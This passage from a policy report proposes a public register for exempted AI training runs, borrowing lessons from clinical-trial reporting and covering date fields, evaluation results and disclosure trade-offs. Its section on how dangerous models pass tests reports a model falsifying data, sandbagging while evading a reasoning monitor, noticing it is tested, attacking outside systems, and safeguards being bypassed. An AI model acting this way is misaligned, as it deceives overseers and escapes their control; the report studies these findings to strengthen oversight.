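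Of the 4,209 such trials, sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 (41 per cent), late for 964 and not at all for 1,523. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31 per cent.

Four features of the law and the register made the count possible:

- The clock starts from a date in the public entry, so outsiders need no access to a sponsor's files.
- A sponsor is responsible for its own data. If a wrong date makes a trial look overdue, the sponsor is in breach for that reason alone.
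- Permission to report late is public. The researchers could therefore leave out 666 trials whose sponsors had a "certificate of delay".
- Where an entry gave a month but no day, the researchers could assume the latest possible date and avoid accusing anyone wrongly.

Whether a trial belongs to an application for approval of a new drug or device is confidential on the register, but it sometimes determines whether the law applies. DeVito and colleagues had to drop every trial where the law's application depended on this. Any fact that determines whether a duty applies to an exempted run should therefore be public too.

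Naming overdue trials on a public website did not produce compliance. The researchers ran such a site, but the share of results posted on time stopped improving in mid-2018. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, had collected no fines, though the researchers estimated that it could have collected over $4 billion.

### Reporting rates in 2025 and 2026

The FDA found in 2026 that 29.6 per cent of the studies very likely to be covered by the law still had no results on the register. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. An independent tracker puts the missing share at 21.5 per cent, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for reporting. Both figures are below the 36 per cent of 2019, though differences in method may explain part of the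 fall. TranspariMED counts only eight warning letters and no fines in the history of the law. It blames the law's drafting, which makes officials search each trial's files to learn whether the law covers it. In October the FDA sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

Other recent studies also found delays in reporting results. According to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026), researchers had posted results within three years for 21 per cent of the public-sector trials that ended in France in 2021, compared with 69 per cent of private-sector ones. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that the average time to posting for newly approved drugs in the United States exceeds the one-year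 legal deadline. *Towards monitoring of global health research* covered 200 trials, of which 15 per cent had results in a journal or register within a year of completion and 58 per cent within four years.

An authority could adapt the journals' original method of withholding something that researchers want. It could refuse new exemptions to any developer with an overdue field, and to that developer's parent company and subsidiaries. This would need no court case, and outsiders could use the register to check that the authority had kept to the rule.

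### Date fields for an exempted run

Without a deadline, a developer that publishes nothing has not visibly done anything wrong. A deadline makes the same silence a breach that anyone with a calendar can detect. A history of changes protects the deadline, because the developer or the authority could otherwise escape it by editing the date. An exempted run needs seven fields for this:

| Field | Content | Abuse it could expose |
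|---|---|---|
| Grant date | Day the authority approved the run | Training before approval |
| Start | Planned day, and later the actual day | Chips at work before the start |
| Latest end | Last day on which training is allowed | Training that continues too long |
| Actual end | Day of the last operation that counts towards the ceiling | A missing final compute figure |
| Extensions | Old date, new date, reason and day of approval | Permission after the fact |
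| Status | Planned, training, suspended, ended or revoked | A "suspended" site that draws full power |
| Version history | Every earlier version, with its date | Quiet rewriting of any field |

The authority must publish the entry before training starts. Of the 200 trials in *Towards monitoring of global health research*, 76 were registered more than 60 days after they began. Such a delay may matter little in a trial that lasts for years, but Alder's 60-day run would be over before its entry appeared.

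The register also has to define its dates. In its letter to Duchesnay, the FDA explains that "completion date" and "primary completion date" mean the same thing under American rules. For the WHO, the completion date is the day researchers collect the last data of any kind. If a trial measures its primary outcome after six months and follows patients for five years, it is complete after six months under the American definition and after five years under the WHO's. A developer could exploit a similar gap by declaring a run over when pre-training ends and continuing with post-training. The start date should therefore be that of the first operation that counts towards the ceiling, including work on teacher models and abandoned versions, and the end date should be that of the last.

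A developer could also avoid every later deadline by never reporting an actual end. To prevent this, the deadlines should run from the latest end if no actual end has been reported by then. Alder's final compute figure would be due no later than 29 May 2028, 30 days after its latest end, whatever Alder reported. The register could then show how many days overdue the figure was, as the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's independent website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* does for American trials.

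Many extensions will be honest, since chips fail and software takes longer than planned, so an extension alone is weak evidence of abuse. Suppose that half of compliant runs and 80 per cent of abusive ones extend their end date. An extension would then be 1.6 times as likely for an abusive run as for a compliant one, and would raise a 5 per cent suspicion of abuse to only 8 per cent. An extension approved after the old date had passed would be much more suspicious, since an honest developer normally knows beforehand that it is running late. The authority should record such an extension as a breach followed by a pardon.

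A version history for Alder might look like this:

| Version | Published | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 February 2028 | First entry, with a latest end of 29 April and a promise to detect 12 cancers |
| 2 | 2 March 2028 | Status changed to "training" |
| 3 | 20 April 2028 | Latest end moved to 29 May because of hardware failures |
| 4 | 30 May 2028 | Status changed to "ended", with an actual end of 29 May |
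| 5 | 10 March 2029 | Promise reduced from 12 cancers to 8 |

In April 2029 the hospitals publish a good result for eight cancers. A reader who saw only version 5 would think that the run ended on its last permitted day and that Alder kept its promise. The history shows that Alder had 90 days instead of the 60 in its first entry, and that it dropped four cancers a month before the test. Alder may have good reasons for both changes, but outsiders can now ask about them.

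A change to an entry is not suspicious in itself, since it may only fill a gap. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* covers 122 trials, of which 95 at first lacked a secondary identification number and only one still lacked it in the last version. Each change should therefore include a short reason, so that readers can tell whether it fills a gap or alters an earlier commitment.

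A complicit authority might also alter the history. DeVito and colleagues downloaded the full American register at least 15 times a month. Anyone who keeps such copies can show that an old version has changed, so the authority should offer the whole register as a single file that a program can fetch every day.

### How far dates limit the compute

The start and end dates limit how much computation a site can perform. At 40 per cent utilisation, Alder's chips can perform 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day, or 3.4 per cent of the ceiling. If Alder kept training at that rate for a week after its latest end date, it would perform another 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the draft treaty's limit for a run without an exemption.

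The precision of the dates affects this calculation, because outsiders have to allow for the longest period that the entry permits:

| Dates in Alder's entry | Longest period | FLOP possible at 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March to 29 April 2028 | 60 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| March to April 2028 | 61 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| First to second quarter of 2028 | 182 days | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2028 | 366 days | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

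Alder's dates happen to fill two calendar months, so giving only the months makes little difference to the run's apparent length. But a 60-day run from 20 March to 18 May would appear as "March to May", which is 92 days. On average, giving only the months adds about 30 days, and giving only the quarters adds about 90. Thirty days is enough for Alder's chips to complete a second run as large as the first. For a run that needs 300 days, 30 more would add only a tenth, so months would be precise enough.

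An authority can also use dates to reinforce the ceiling. Alder needs 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation. A 45-day period would leave room for breakdowns but reduce the computation its chips could perform from twice the ceiling to one and a half times. Alder could still ask for an extension, and the request would be public.

At a shared site as large as Abilene, dates limit how much compute a run could have used only if the entry also gives the number of chips assigned to the run.

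### What dates reveal about a release

Dates were not among the five items that drug companies wanted to hide, even though the companies compete to be first with a new medicine. This is some evidence that rivals gain little from trial dates, but they would gain more from the dates of AI training runs. Krleža-Jerić puts the time from the idea for a trial to an available treatment at 10 to 15 years, so the start date of one trial is a poor guide to when a drug will go on sale. A developer can release a general-purpose model within months of finishing its training. A rival who knew the end date could guess roughly when the model would be released and bring forward its own announcement.

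The dates reveal less in Alder's case, because hospitals have to test the model first and the entry already gives a date for their results. The latest end date is also a limit rather than a plan, so a developer that expects to finish on 10 April but has permission until 29 April reveals only the later date until it stops. The actual end date reveals more, but by then the developer has its model and rivals have little time left to react.

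Exact days are worth publishing for a run's start, latest permitted end and actual end, because quarters are too coarse for any run shorter than about a year. If a developer can show that exact dates would harm it, the authority could publish only the months during the run and the exact days within 30 days of its end. It should still hold the developer to the exact dates throughout. Outsiders could not then spot a short overrun while it was happening, but they could later compare the dates with electricity records for those weeks.

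## Evaluation outcomes: published safety reports on frontier models

A developer can keep to its dates, compute ceiling and stated purpose and still produce a model that can break into a power company's network. Officials approve a run before it starts, so only tests of the trained model can show whether a run they approved as harmless produced a dangerous model.

In an evaluation, testers give an AI model a set of tasks, score its answers or actions, and often compare the score with a threshold chosen beforehand. Evaluations can measure abilities, such as finding flaws in software, or behaviour, such as whether the model respects a restriction that makes its task harder. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their day, publish the results in long reports called system cards, usually when they release the model.

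### A safety report from September 2026

A recent example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026. OpenAI rates its models in three risk areas, with levels that include "High" and "Critical". Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. It reached High in biology and chemistry and stayed below High in self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

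A High rating in biology means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. One of OpenAI's four tests has 322 questions about virology experiments, written for the non-profit SecureBio. A response earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22 per cent. OpenAI set the threshold at 31 per cent, roughly the score that the top fifth of them would beat.

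| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts refusals as successes because OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score may reflect refusal rather than a lack of ability. Astra declined to answer fully about 16 of the 60 questions in the third test, and the adjustment moves its score from 17 points below the threshold to 10 points above. On the adjusted scores, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High.

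### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, makes some of this reporting compulsory. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer that releases a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report giving the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card that includes these items counts as the report.

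The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

The law does not specify how detailed a summary must be, and it does not require outside evaluation, so a developer could lawfully report that no outsiders had taken part. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the campaign group ARI, warns that without a robust requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

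Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This rule is worth copying because readers can at least see that something is missing and ask why.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million during drafting. They also removed assessments of models that developers use only internally from the public reports. Large developers instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public has no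 right to see them. Under a halt this would be a serious gap, since a developer may never release the model from an exempted run. The register should therefore require evaluation results when training ends, whether or not the developer releases the model.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the law for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, a year after it passed. They describe it as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check. They value the law mainly as a source of evidence for later policy, and conclude that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models. Basic choices, such as how detailed companies' published safety frameworks should be, were still undecided. The reviewers have direct knowledge of the subject, and some have since joined Anthropic,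 OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

Verification also matters little if nobody acts on the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and specialist organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86 per cent) received no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard. Companies may have fixed some problems without announcing it, so the true share without a response is probably lower. A register should therefore publish each result together with what the authority did about it.

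Frontier developers may face stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given them until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Three federal proposals would create a regulator that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim et al., 2026) reports that California's new proposals include independent monitors inside AI companies.

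### Which statements an outsider can test

A system card mixes claims that anyone could check with claims that only the developer can. These are all from the Astra card:

| Claim | Could an outsider test it? |
|---|---|
| Astra scores 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a public set of medical tasks | Yes, by running the same tasks |
| It scores 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into attacks | Only with special access, because the public version refuses most such work |
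| Irregular, a security company, saw it solve 86 of 226 hacking challenges | Partly, since Irregular can confirm or deny it |
| It drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated tasks, against 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol | No, the tasks come from OpenAI's internal work |
| Its safeguards are sufficient for public release | No, the decision relied on a confidential internal report |

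Even claims that outsiders can test may contain mistakes. On 22 September, 19 days after publication, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the test incorrectly. The card records this revision in a dated list of changes, and a register entry needs a similar version history.

Readers may also be unable to judge a published number. In the essay *GPT 6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next*, one reviewer of the card worked out that the few large jumps in the biology scores probably came from the adjustment for refusals. But the reviewer lacked the time and biological expertise to assess the choice of tests or the position of the Critical thresholds. Most journalists and small governments would be even less able to do so.

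### How a dangerous model can pass

Tests can miss some of a model's abilities. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because better prompting, more training or more time might reveal more. The Astra card reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning software with all its defences in place. But when OpenAI's staff gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, it broke into the official release of a browser after 41 hours of work in total and gained control of an operating system within 12 hours. The two teams may have defined "hardened" differently, but a reader who saw only Irregular's result would have underestimated the model.

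A small number of trials can also miss rare behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification.

A model may also deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of its deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag in secret. Because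 Astra was following instructions, the experiment is evidence that it can hide its abilities, but not that it does so unprompted.

Models increasingly detect that they are being tested. Apollo found that 50.6 per cent of Astra's samples at its highest reasoning setting mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate was 41.1 per cent at the next setting down, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence in either direction.

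Finally, developers choose most of the tests. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether Astra would attack computers outside its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4 per cent of attempts and Astra in none. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated a similar problem. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts (12 per cent) when its instructions left internet access unclear, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the AISI environment was a simulation, so its behaviour on a real network might differ. Even so, OpenAI's result of zero came from one scenario, and AISI found failures by testing a different one.

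Developers have similar freedom in choosing thresholds. While preparing the Astra card, OpenAI retired two tests for the Critical level in biology and introduced three new ones. It set the new thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and called them preliminary. On one test, predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. It also scored below the old thresholds on the retired tests, so the switch did not change the verdict. One retired test was faulty because the name of a file setting gave away part of the answer. An authority should still fix the tests and thresholds before an exempted run starts, for the same reason that trial registers fix outcomes in advance.

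A pass is more reassuring when the tests are better at catching dangerous models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider sees a 5 per cent chance that a run has produced a dangerous model. If the model passes demanding tests that catch 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless ones, that chance falls to 1.1 per cent. If the developer picks easy tests that catch only 30 per cent, with the same rate of false alarms, a pass lowers the chance only to 3.7 per cent. The register would show "passed" in both cases.

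### Who tested the model, and which version

Outsiders can tell a demanding test from an easy one only if the entry describes the evaluation. The Astra card includes this kind of detail about several outside evaluators, including these four:

| Evaluator | Subject | Access and conditions | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Attacks outside the assigned task; whether monitors could catch misbehaviour | Simulated systems, with no real network | Too little time to finish its tests of monitoring in long tasks |
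| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | A near-final version for three days, with fast access and visible reasoning on two | Frequent awareness of being tested |
| SecureBio | Biological abilities | A pre-release version and one trained not to refuse, with safety filters off | Doubts about whether the best answer would work in practice |
| Irregular | Hacking | Sandboxes without internet access | No successful attack on fully hardened targets |

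Three of these conditions should have their own fields: access to the model's reasoning, testing time, and model version. Reading the model's reasoning helps testers notice when it is hiding something. Apollo's three days of testing were very short for a model that took up to 41 hours in a single trial to show its hacking abilities. The version matters most, because one training run can produce several models with different safeguards.

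Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Testing only Fable could therefore miss dangerous abilities that the training run produced. Safeguards can change test results greatly. With its normal safeguards, OpenAI's Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92 per cent under the access that OpenAI gives vetted security professionals. The authority has to know what the model can do without safeguards, since the developer's own staff, or a thief, could remove them.

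Safeguards can also change after the test. AISI found a way around the safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, with six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version. The public therefore had to rely on the company's word. For an exempted run, the evaluator should test the finished model and check it against the cryptographic fingerprint in the register, so that nobody can substitute a weaker model.

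Independence is harder to record in a single field than access is. An evaluator's name lets outsiders look up its owners, other clients and past reports. The entry should also record who paid for the work, who chose the tests, and whether the developer could edit or block the findings. If the authority may be complicit, an evaluator from the same country offers little protection, so at least one should come from a state that did not grant the exemption. The test date matters because the model may have changed since then, and newer techniques may reveal abilities the original testers missed.

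### Full scores, threshold results or "reviewed"

An authority could publish every score, or a result against a preset threshold in each risk area, or only the fact that somebody had reviewed the model. Applied to Astra, the three forms would look like this:

| Form | Example | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 55.8 per cent on virology, 63.1 after adjustment, and dozens more | Recalculate the adjustments, see how close the model is to a threshold, question the choice of tests |
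| Threshold result | Cybersecurity: Critical. Biology and chemistry: High. Self-improvement: below High | Compare the result with incidents, leaks and later tests |
| "Reviewed" | Reviewed on 3 September 2026 | Notice if there was no review |

The entry "Reviewed" is almost no evidence about an evaluation's outcome, because it would be true of both a harmless model and a dangerous one. Similarly, Japan submitted every required item for its whaling permits and still broke the whaling moratorium.

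A threshold result commits the authority to a claim that could turn out to be false. If the register lists a model as below the threshold for cyberattacks and the model then breaks into a bank's computer systems, outsiders know that either the test or the entry was wrong. An engineer who saw the model write working attacks during training would know sooner. A threshold result is also easier for most readers to judge than dozens of specialist scores, which the reviewer of the Astra card could not judge. It doesn't show how narrowly a model passed, but inspectors can see the exact scores in the confidential file.

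The register should give a separate result for each risk area, since readers could not tell from a single overall verdict whether the concern was biological viruses or hacking. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, finds that all the American bills it examined cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed by AI with minimal human control. Most add loss of control over AI, and the EU also includes societal risks such as large-scale manipulation. A register could start with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Under a halt, it also needs to cover the ability to do AI research, because a model that can design better training methods would help its owner get more out of every later run.

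"Below" and "reached" are too few options. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology as a precaution, and noted that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion, so evaluators also need "not ruled out". They need "not tested" as well, with a reason, or an authority could leave an awkward area blank. An invented entry for Alder, whose model reads medical scans, might look like this:

| Field | Content |
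|---|---|
| Evaluator | A public safety institute in country B, paid by the authority |
| Choice of tests | Made by the authority and published on 14 February 2028 |
| Access | The finished model, matching its fingerprint, without safeguards, for 20 days |
| Dates | 2 to 21 May 2028 |
| Results | Weapons, cyberattacks and AI research: below threshold. Loss of control: not tested, because the model only lists suspected cancers |
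| Action | None required |

The tests for Alder should be short. If the model accepts only scans, the evaluator can confirm this in an afternoon and spend the rest of the time looking for hidden abilities. If it answers questions about chemistry, either the purpose stated in its entry was false or the training data were far broader than Alder declared. Either would justify an investigation, even if the model scored low on every test.

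The action field follows from the Belfer Center's findings and should state whether the authority has restricted the model, ordered its deletion, revoked the exemption or taken no action. An entry with "reached" under cyberattacks and "none" under action would embarrass the authority, and other governments could use it immediately.

### What results tell rivals and criminals

OpenAI already withholds some details of its tests. It did not name the browser and operating system that Astra had attacked, or explain how the attacks worked, because their makers might not have fixed the flaws. It also shares its detailed scenarios of how someone might make a biological weapon only with selected outside experts. A register should not publish such details either, since they help criminals directly and outsiders don't need them to recognise a breach.

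Scores are less dangerous than methods but can still guide an attacker. A table of scores on 20 biology tests would show which steps of making a weapon the model can help with, and so which questions to ask it. Rivals could also combine exact scores with the compute figure to judge how efficiently the developer trains. A threshold result reveals only that the model is capable in a broad area.

Even publishing that much is risky when the result is "reached", because every intelligence service would learn that a particular company holds a model worth stealing and roughly how much compute it takes to make one. But if the authority hid the result, outsiders would learn nothing from the one field that measures danger directly, and other authorities might approve similar runs without knowing what those runs could produce.

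A short delay in publication reduces the problem. The developer should not use the model, even internally, until the evaluator has finished. If the model reaches a threshold, the authority could make sure the developer has secured or deleted it before publishing the result. The result would still be due within 30 days of the end of training, the same deadline as for the final compute figure. Until then, the register would list the result as pending and show its due date. A "below" result is of little use to thieves and rivals, so the authority can publish it immediately.

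## Training data, architecture and other details that reveal more than they verify

Rivals can learn more from how a developer trained a model than from its test results. Under two published proposals, developers would provide some of this information, but neither proposal was designed for a public register of exemptions.

Belfield lists facts that companies could share before a large training run, with the public or, for sensitive items, only with their home governments and other trusted bodies. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national registry that developers would have to join before releasing a frontier model. Only approved officials could read it, and the public could check only whether a developer had registered a particular model. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) had earlier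 proposed a similar registry, also with confidential reporting. Hadfield, who co-wrote both proposals, had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018.

| Item | Belfield | McKernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Description, including any biological sequences and protection against tampering | Amount, and types ticked on a list |
| Model size | Not listed | Total and active parameters |
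| Architecture | Not listed | General type, layers and notable innovations |
| Training methods and code | Not listed | Only whether the code is public |
| Chips | Total capacity of each cluster, its location and owner | Total capacity; less strongly, number and type of chips |
| Security | Physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures | Measures that protect the parameters, data and code |

Both lists also include compute and evaluations. McKernon and colleagues want secrecy partly because the information could help competitors, thieves and saboteurs. They add that a private registry would be quicker to set up and would meet less resistance from companies. Company resistance matters little under a halt, because a developer that wants an exemption has to accept the conditions.

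### Training data

A list of data types is a good check on a narrow exemption. McKernon and colleagues suggest categories such as text, images, audio, video, and biological or chemical data. If Alder ticks only "images" and its released model can write software, anyone who uses the model can see that the entry is false. The list is almost useless for general-purpose models, because nearly all their developers would tick most of the boxes.

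Rivals learn little from the types of training data, but they could learn a great deal from its sources and proportions and how the developer cleaned it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year. Over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that would be roughly a million-fold gain, which seems too large for the differences between the two models' designs to explain. Better data may account for much of it, along with designs whose advantage grows with the size of the run. This indirect evidence suggests that the choice of data may be among a developer's most valuable secrets.

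Companies also keep their training data sources secret because a detailed list could help copyright holders sue them. An authority has no duty to protect companies from such lawsuits, but outsiders do not need the sources to recognise a model trained for the wrong purpose.

### Model size

Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token. Pre-training compute depends on the number of parameters in use, called active parameters, rather than the total.

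An outsider who knows a model's active parameters and training tokens can estimate its pre-training compute at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's report, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, activates 49 billion of them and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total number of parameters would overstate the compute 33-fold. If a register had listed a ceiling of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that run, the report's figures would have contradicted it.

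This check works because DeepSeek published the figures and released the parameters, which anyone can count. A field for model size would add almost nothing for open models, and outsiders could hardly check it for models offered only as an online service.

Publishing a parameter range would not help either. "Between 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters" covers both DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion, and GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, with 744 billion. By the same rule, pre-training GLM-5 took almost three times as much compute as pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

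### Architecture, training methods and code

Developers copy one another's published designs. According to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, Moonshot AI based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3's architecture within months of that model's release, scaling it up to a trillion parameters. Raschka, who writes about model design, lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Ling 2.5 and Mistral Large 3 among the models that now use DeepSeek's method of saving memory.

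Zhipu's report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes one such case. Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each token in a text to the others, and the computation this takes rises with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek had published a design that compares each token only with those that matter most. Zhipu adopted it and could then process texts of 128,000 tokens at half the cost in chips. It also tried alternatives on a smaller model, but even the best of these lost 7.33 points on one long-text test. Adapting GLM-5 to DeepSeek's design took 20 billion tokens of training, compared with the 943.7 billion that DeepSeek had used for its own model. Some of that saving may come from Zhipu's own methods, but DeepSeek's publication spared Zhipu from having to invent the design.

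Developers that choose to publish their methods can benefit from one another's work. For example, DeepSeek-V4 uses Muon, an algorithm from other researchers' papers, for faster and more stable training. A developer that had to publish its methods to get an exemption might receive nothing in return.

Secrecy gives only limited protection, however. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* concludes that "nothing stays secret forever". Since January 2026, the best models with public parameters have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Open models catch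 up partly by training on the outputs of closed models, which secrecy about methods cannot prevent.

Even so, a few months' protection matters more under a halt. The draft treaty restricts research into more efficient training, so rivals would find it harder to discover the same methods themselves. Publishing an exempted developer's methods could also weaken the halt by making permitted runs more powerful. If a published method made training four times as efficient, a run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that used to take 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3's training took.

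Outsiders would gain little from these details. To confirm that a developer had used the training program it published, they would have to repeat much of the run, which the halt would forbid. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that officials would also struggle to verify descriptions of architecture, which might tempt developers to keep them vague. They ask for enough detail to distinguish a model from similar ones but not enough to copy it.

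*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 share the same main design and differ in details. Outsiders would therefore learn almost nothing if the register published only the general type of architecture, while publishing the details would give rivals information they want.

### Chip inventories and security

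A full inventory would list every chip a developer owns or rents, not only those assigned to the exempted run. Outsiders could compare the inventory with satellite images and company accounts, but for the largest companies they can already make rough estimates without it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

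An inventory of all a developer's chips would show rivals how many other projects the developer could run, and it could help attackers choose a target. It would not show what the chips outside the exempted run were used for. McKernon and colleagues recommend against collecting detailed hardware information even in a confidential registry. To check the exempted run, outsiders need only the type and number of chips assigned to it.

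Security matters because a thief who steals an exempted model gets the result of a large training run without an exemption. But publishing a list of guards, locks and software defences would help thieves, and outsiders could seldom show that the list was wrong before a theft. Belfield suggests that the company publicly state whether its security is good enough and give governments the details, such as its level on the five-step security scale from the research organisation RAND.

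A company's own claim that its site is secure is weak evidence because almost every company would say the same. An inspector's confirmation that the site met a named security standard on a given date would be better. If the authority forbids training until the site has passed, the register will list every run in progress as having passed, so thieves cannot use it to find the weakest site.

### What harmless fields reveal together

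Belfield argues that outsiders can check dates, compute, the amount of data and expected capability against one another. Scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's size, data, compute and performance, link these quantities. If the figures are inconsistent, outsiders have a reason to ask questions. But rivals can use the same relationships to calculate what a developer did not publish.

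Suppose two released models get the same score on a public test, and the register lists 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the first and 5 × 10²⁴ for the second. The second developer's methods then appear about four times as efficient, although neither entry mentions them. Researchers already make such comparisons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress by finding models that match an earlier model's capability with less compute. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, much more speculatively, o1 at 4 × 10²⁵.

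Rounding the compute hides small differences but not a fourfold one. If the two ceilings were 2 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and the register rounded each figure up to the next tenth of the ceiling, the true ratio would lie between 3.6 and 5. Counting all the work, not only the final training run, obscures the comparison more. In the earlier breakdown of Alder's project, the final model took only 6 × 10²⁴ of the 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the first developer had the same proportions and the second had trained only its final model, their final runs would differ by a factor of 1.7.

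Publishing threshold results instead of exact scores also helps, but only if the developer never releases the model. Anyone can test a released one.

A training run's dates and total compute together reveal the developer's computing capacity. A developer that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days averaged 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that takes about 19,500 H100-equivalents. If the same run had taken 120 days, about 4,900 would have been enough. A rival could therefore estimate how soon the developer could finish another run of that size.

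If the entry also gives the number of chips, as it should, the same arithmetic reveals average utilisation, the most sensitive piece of calibration data. For example, if Alder's 10,000 H100-equivalents worked for 60 days and the register gives the compute used as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, average utilisation would be 16 to 18 per cent in 16-bit arithmetic. If the run had lasted only 25 days, it would be 37 to 42 per cent. Rivals would learn roughly how busy Alder kept its chips, but not how its engineers achieved that. The average also includes breakdowns and idle days, so it may understate the utilisation the software can achieve. This disclosure seems acceptable, because outsiders could hardly check the ceiling without those three fields.

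### How long a fourfold lead lasts

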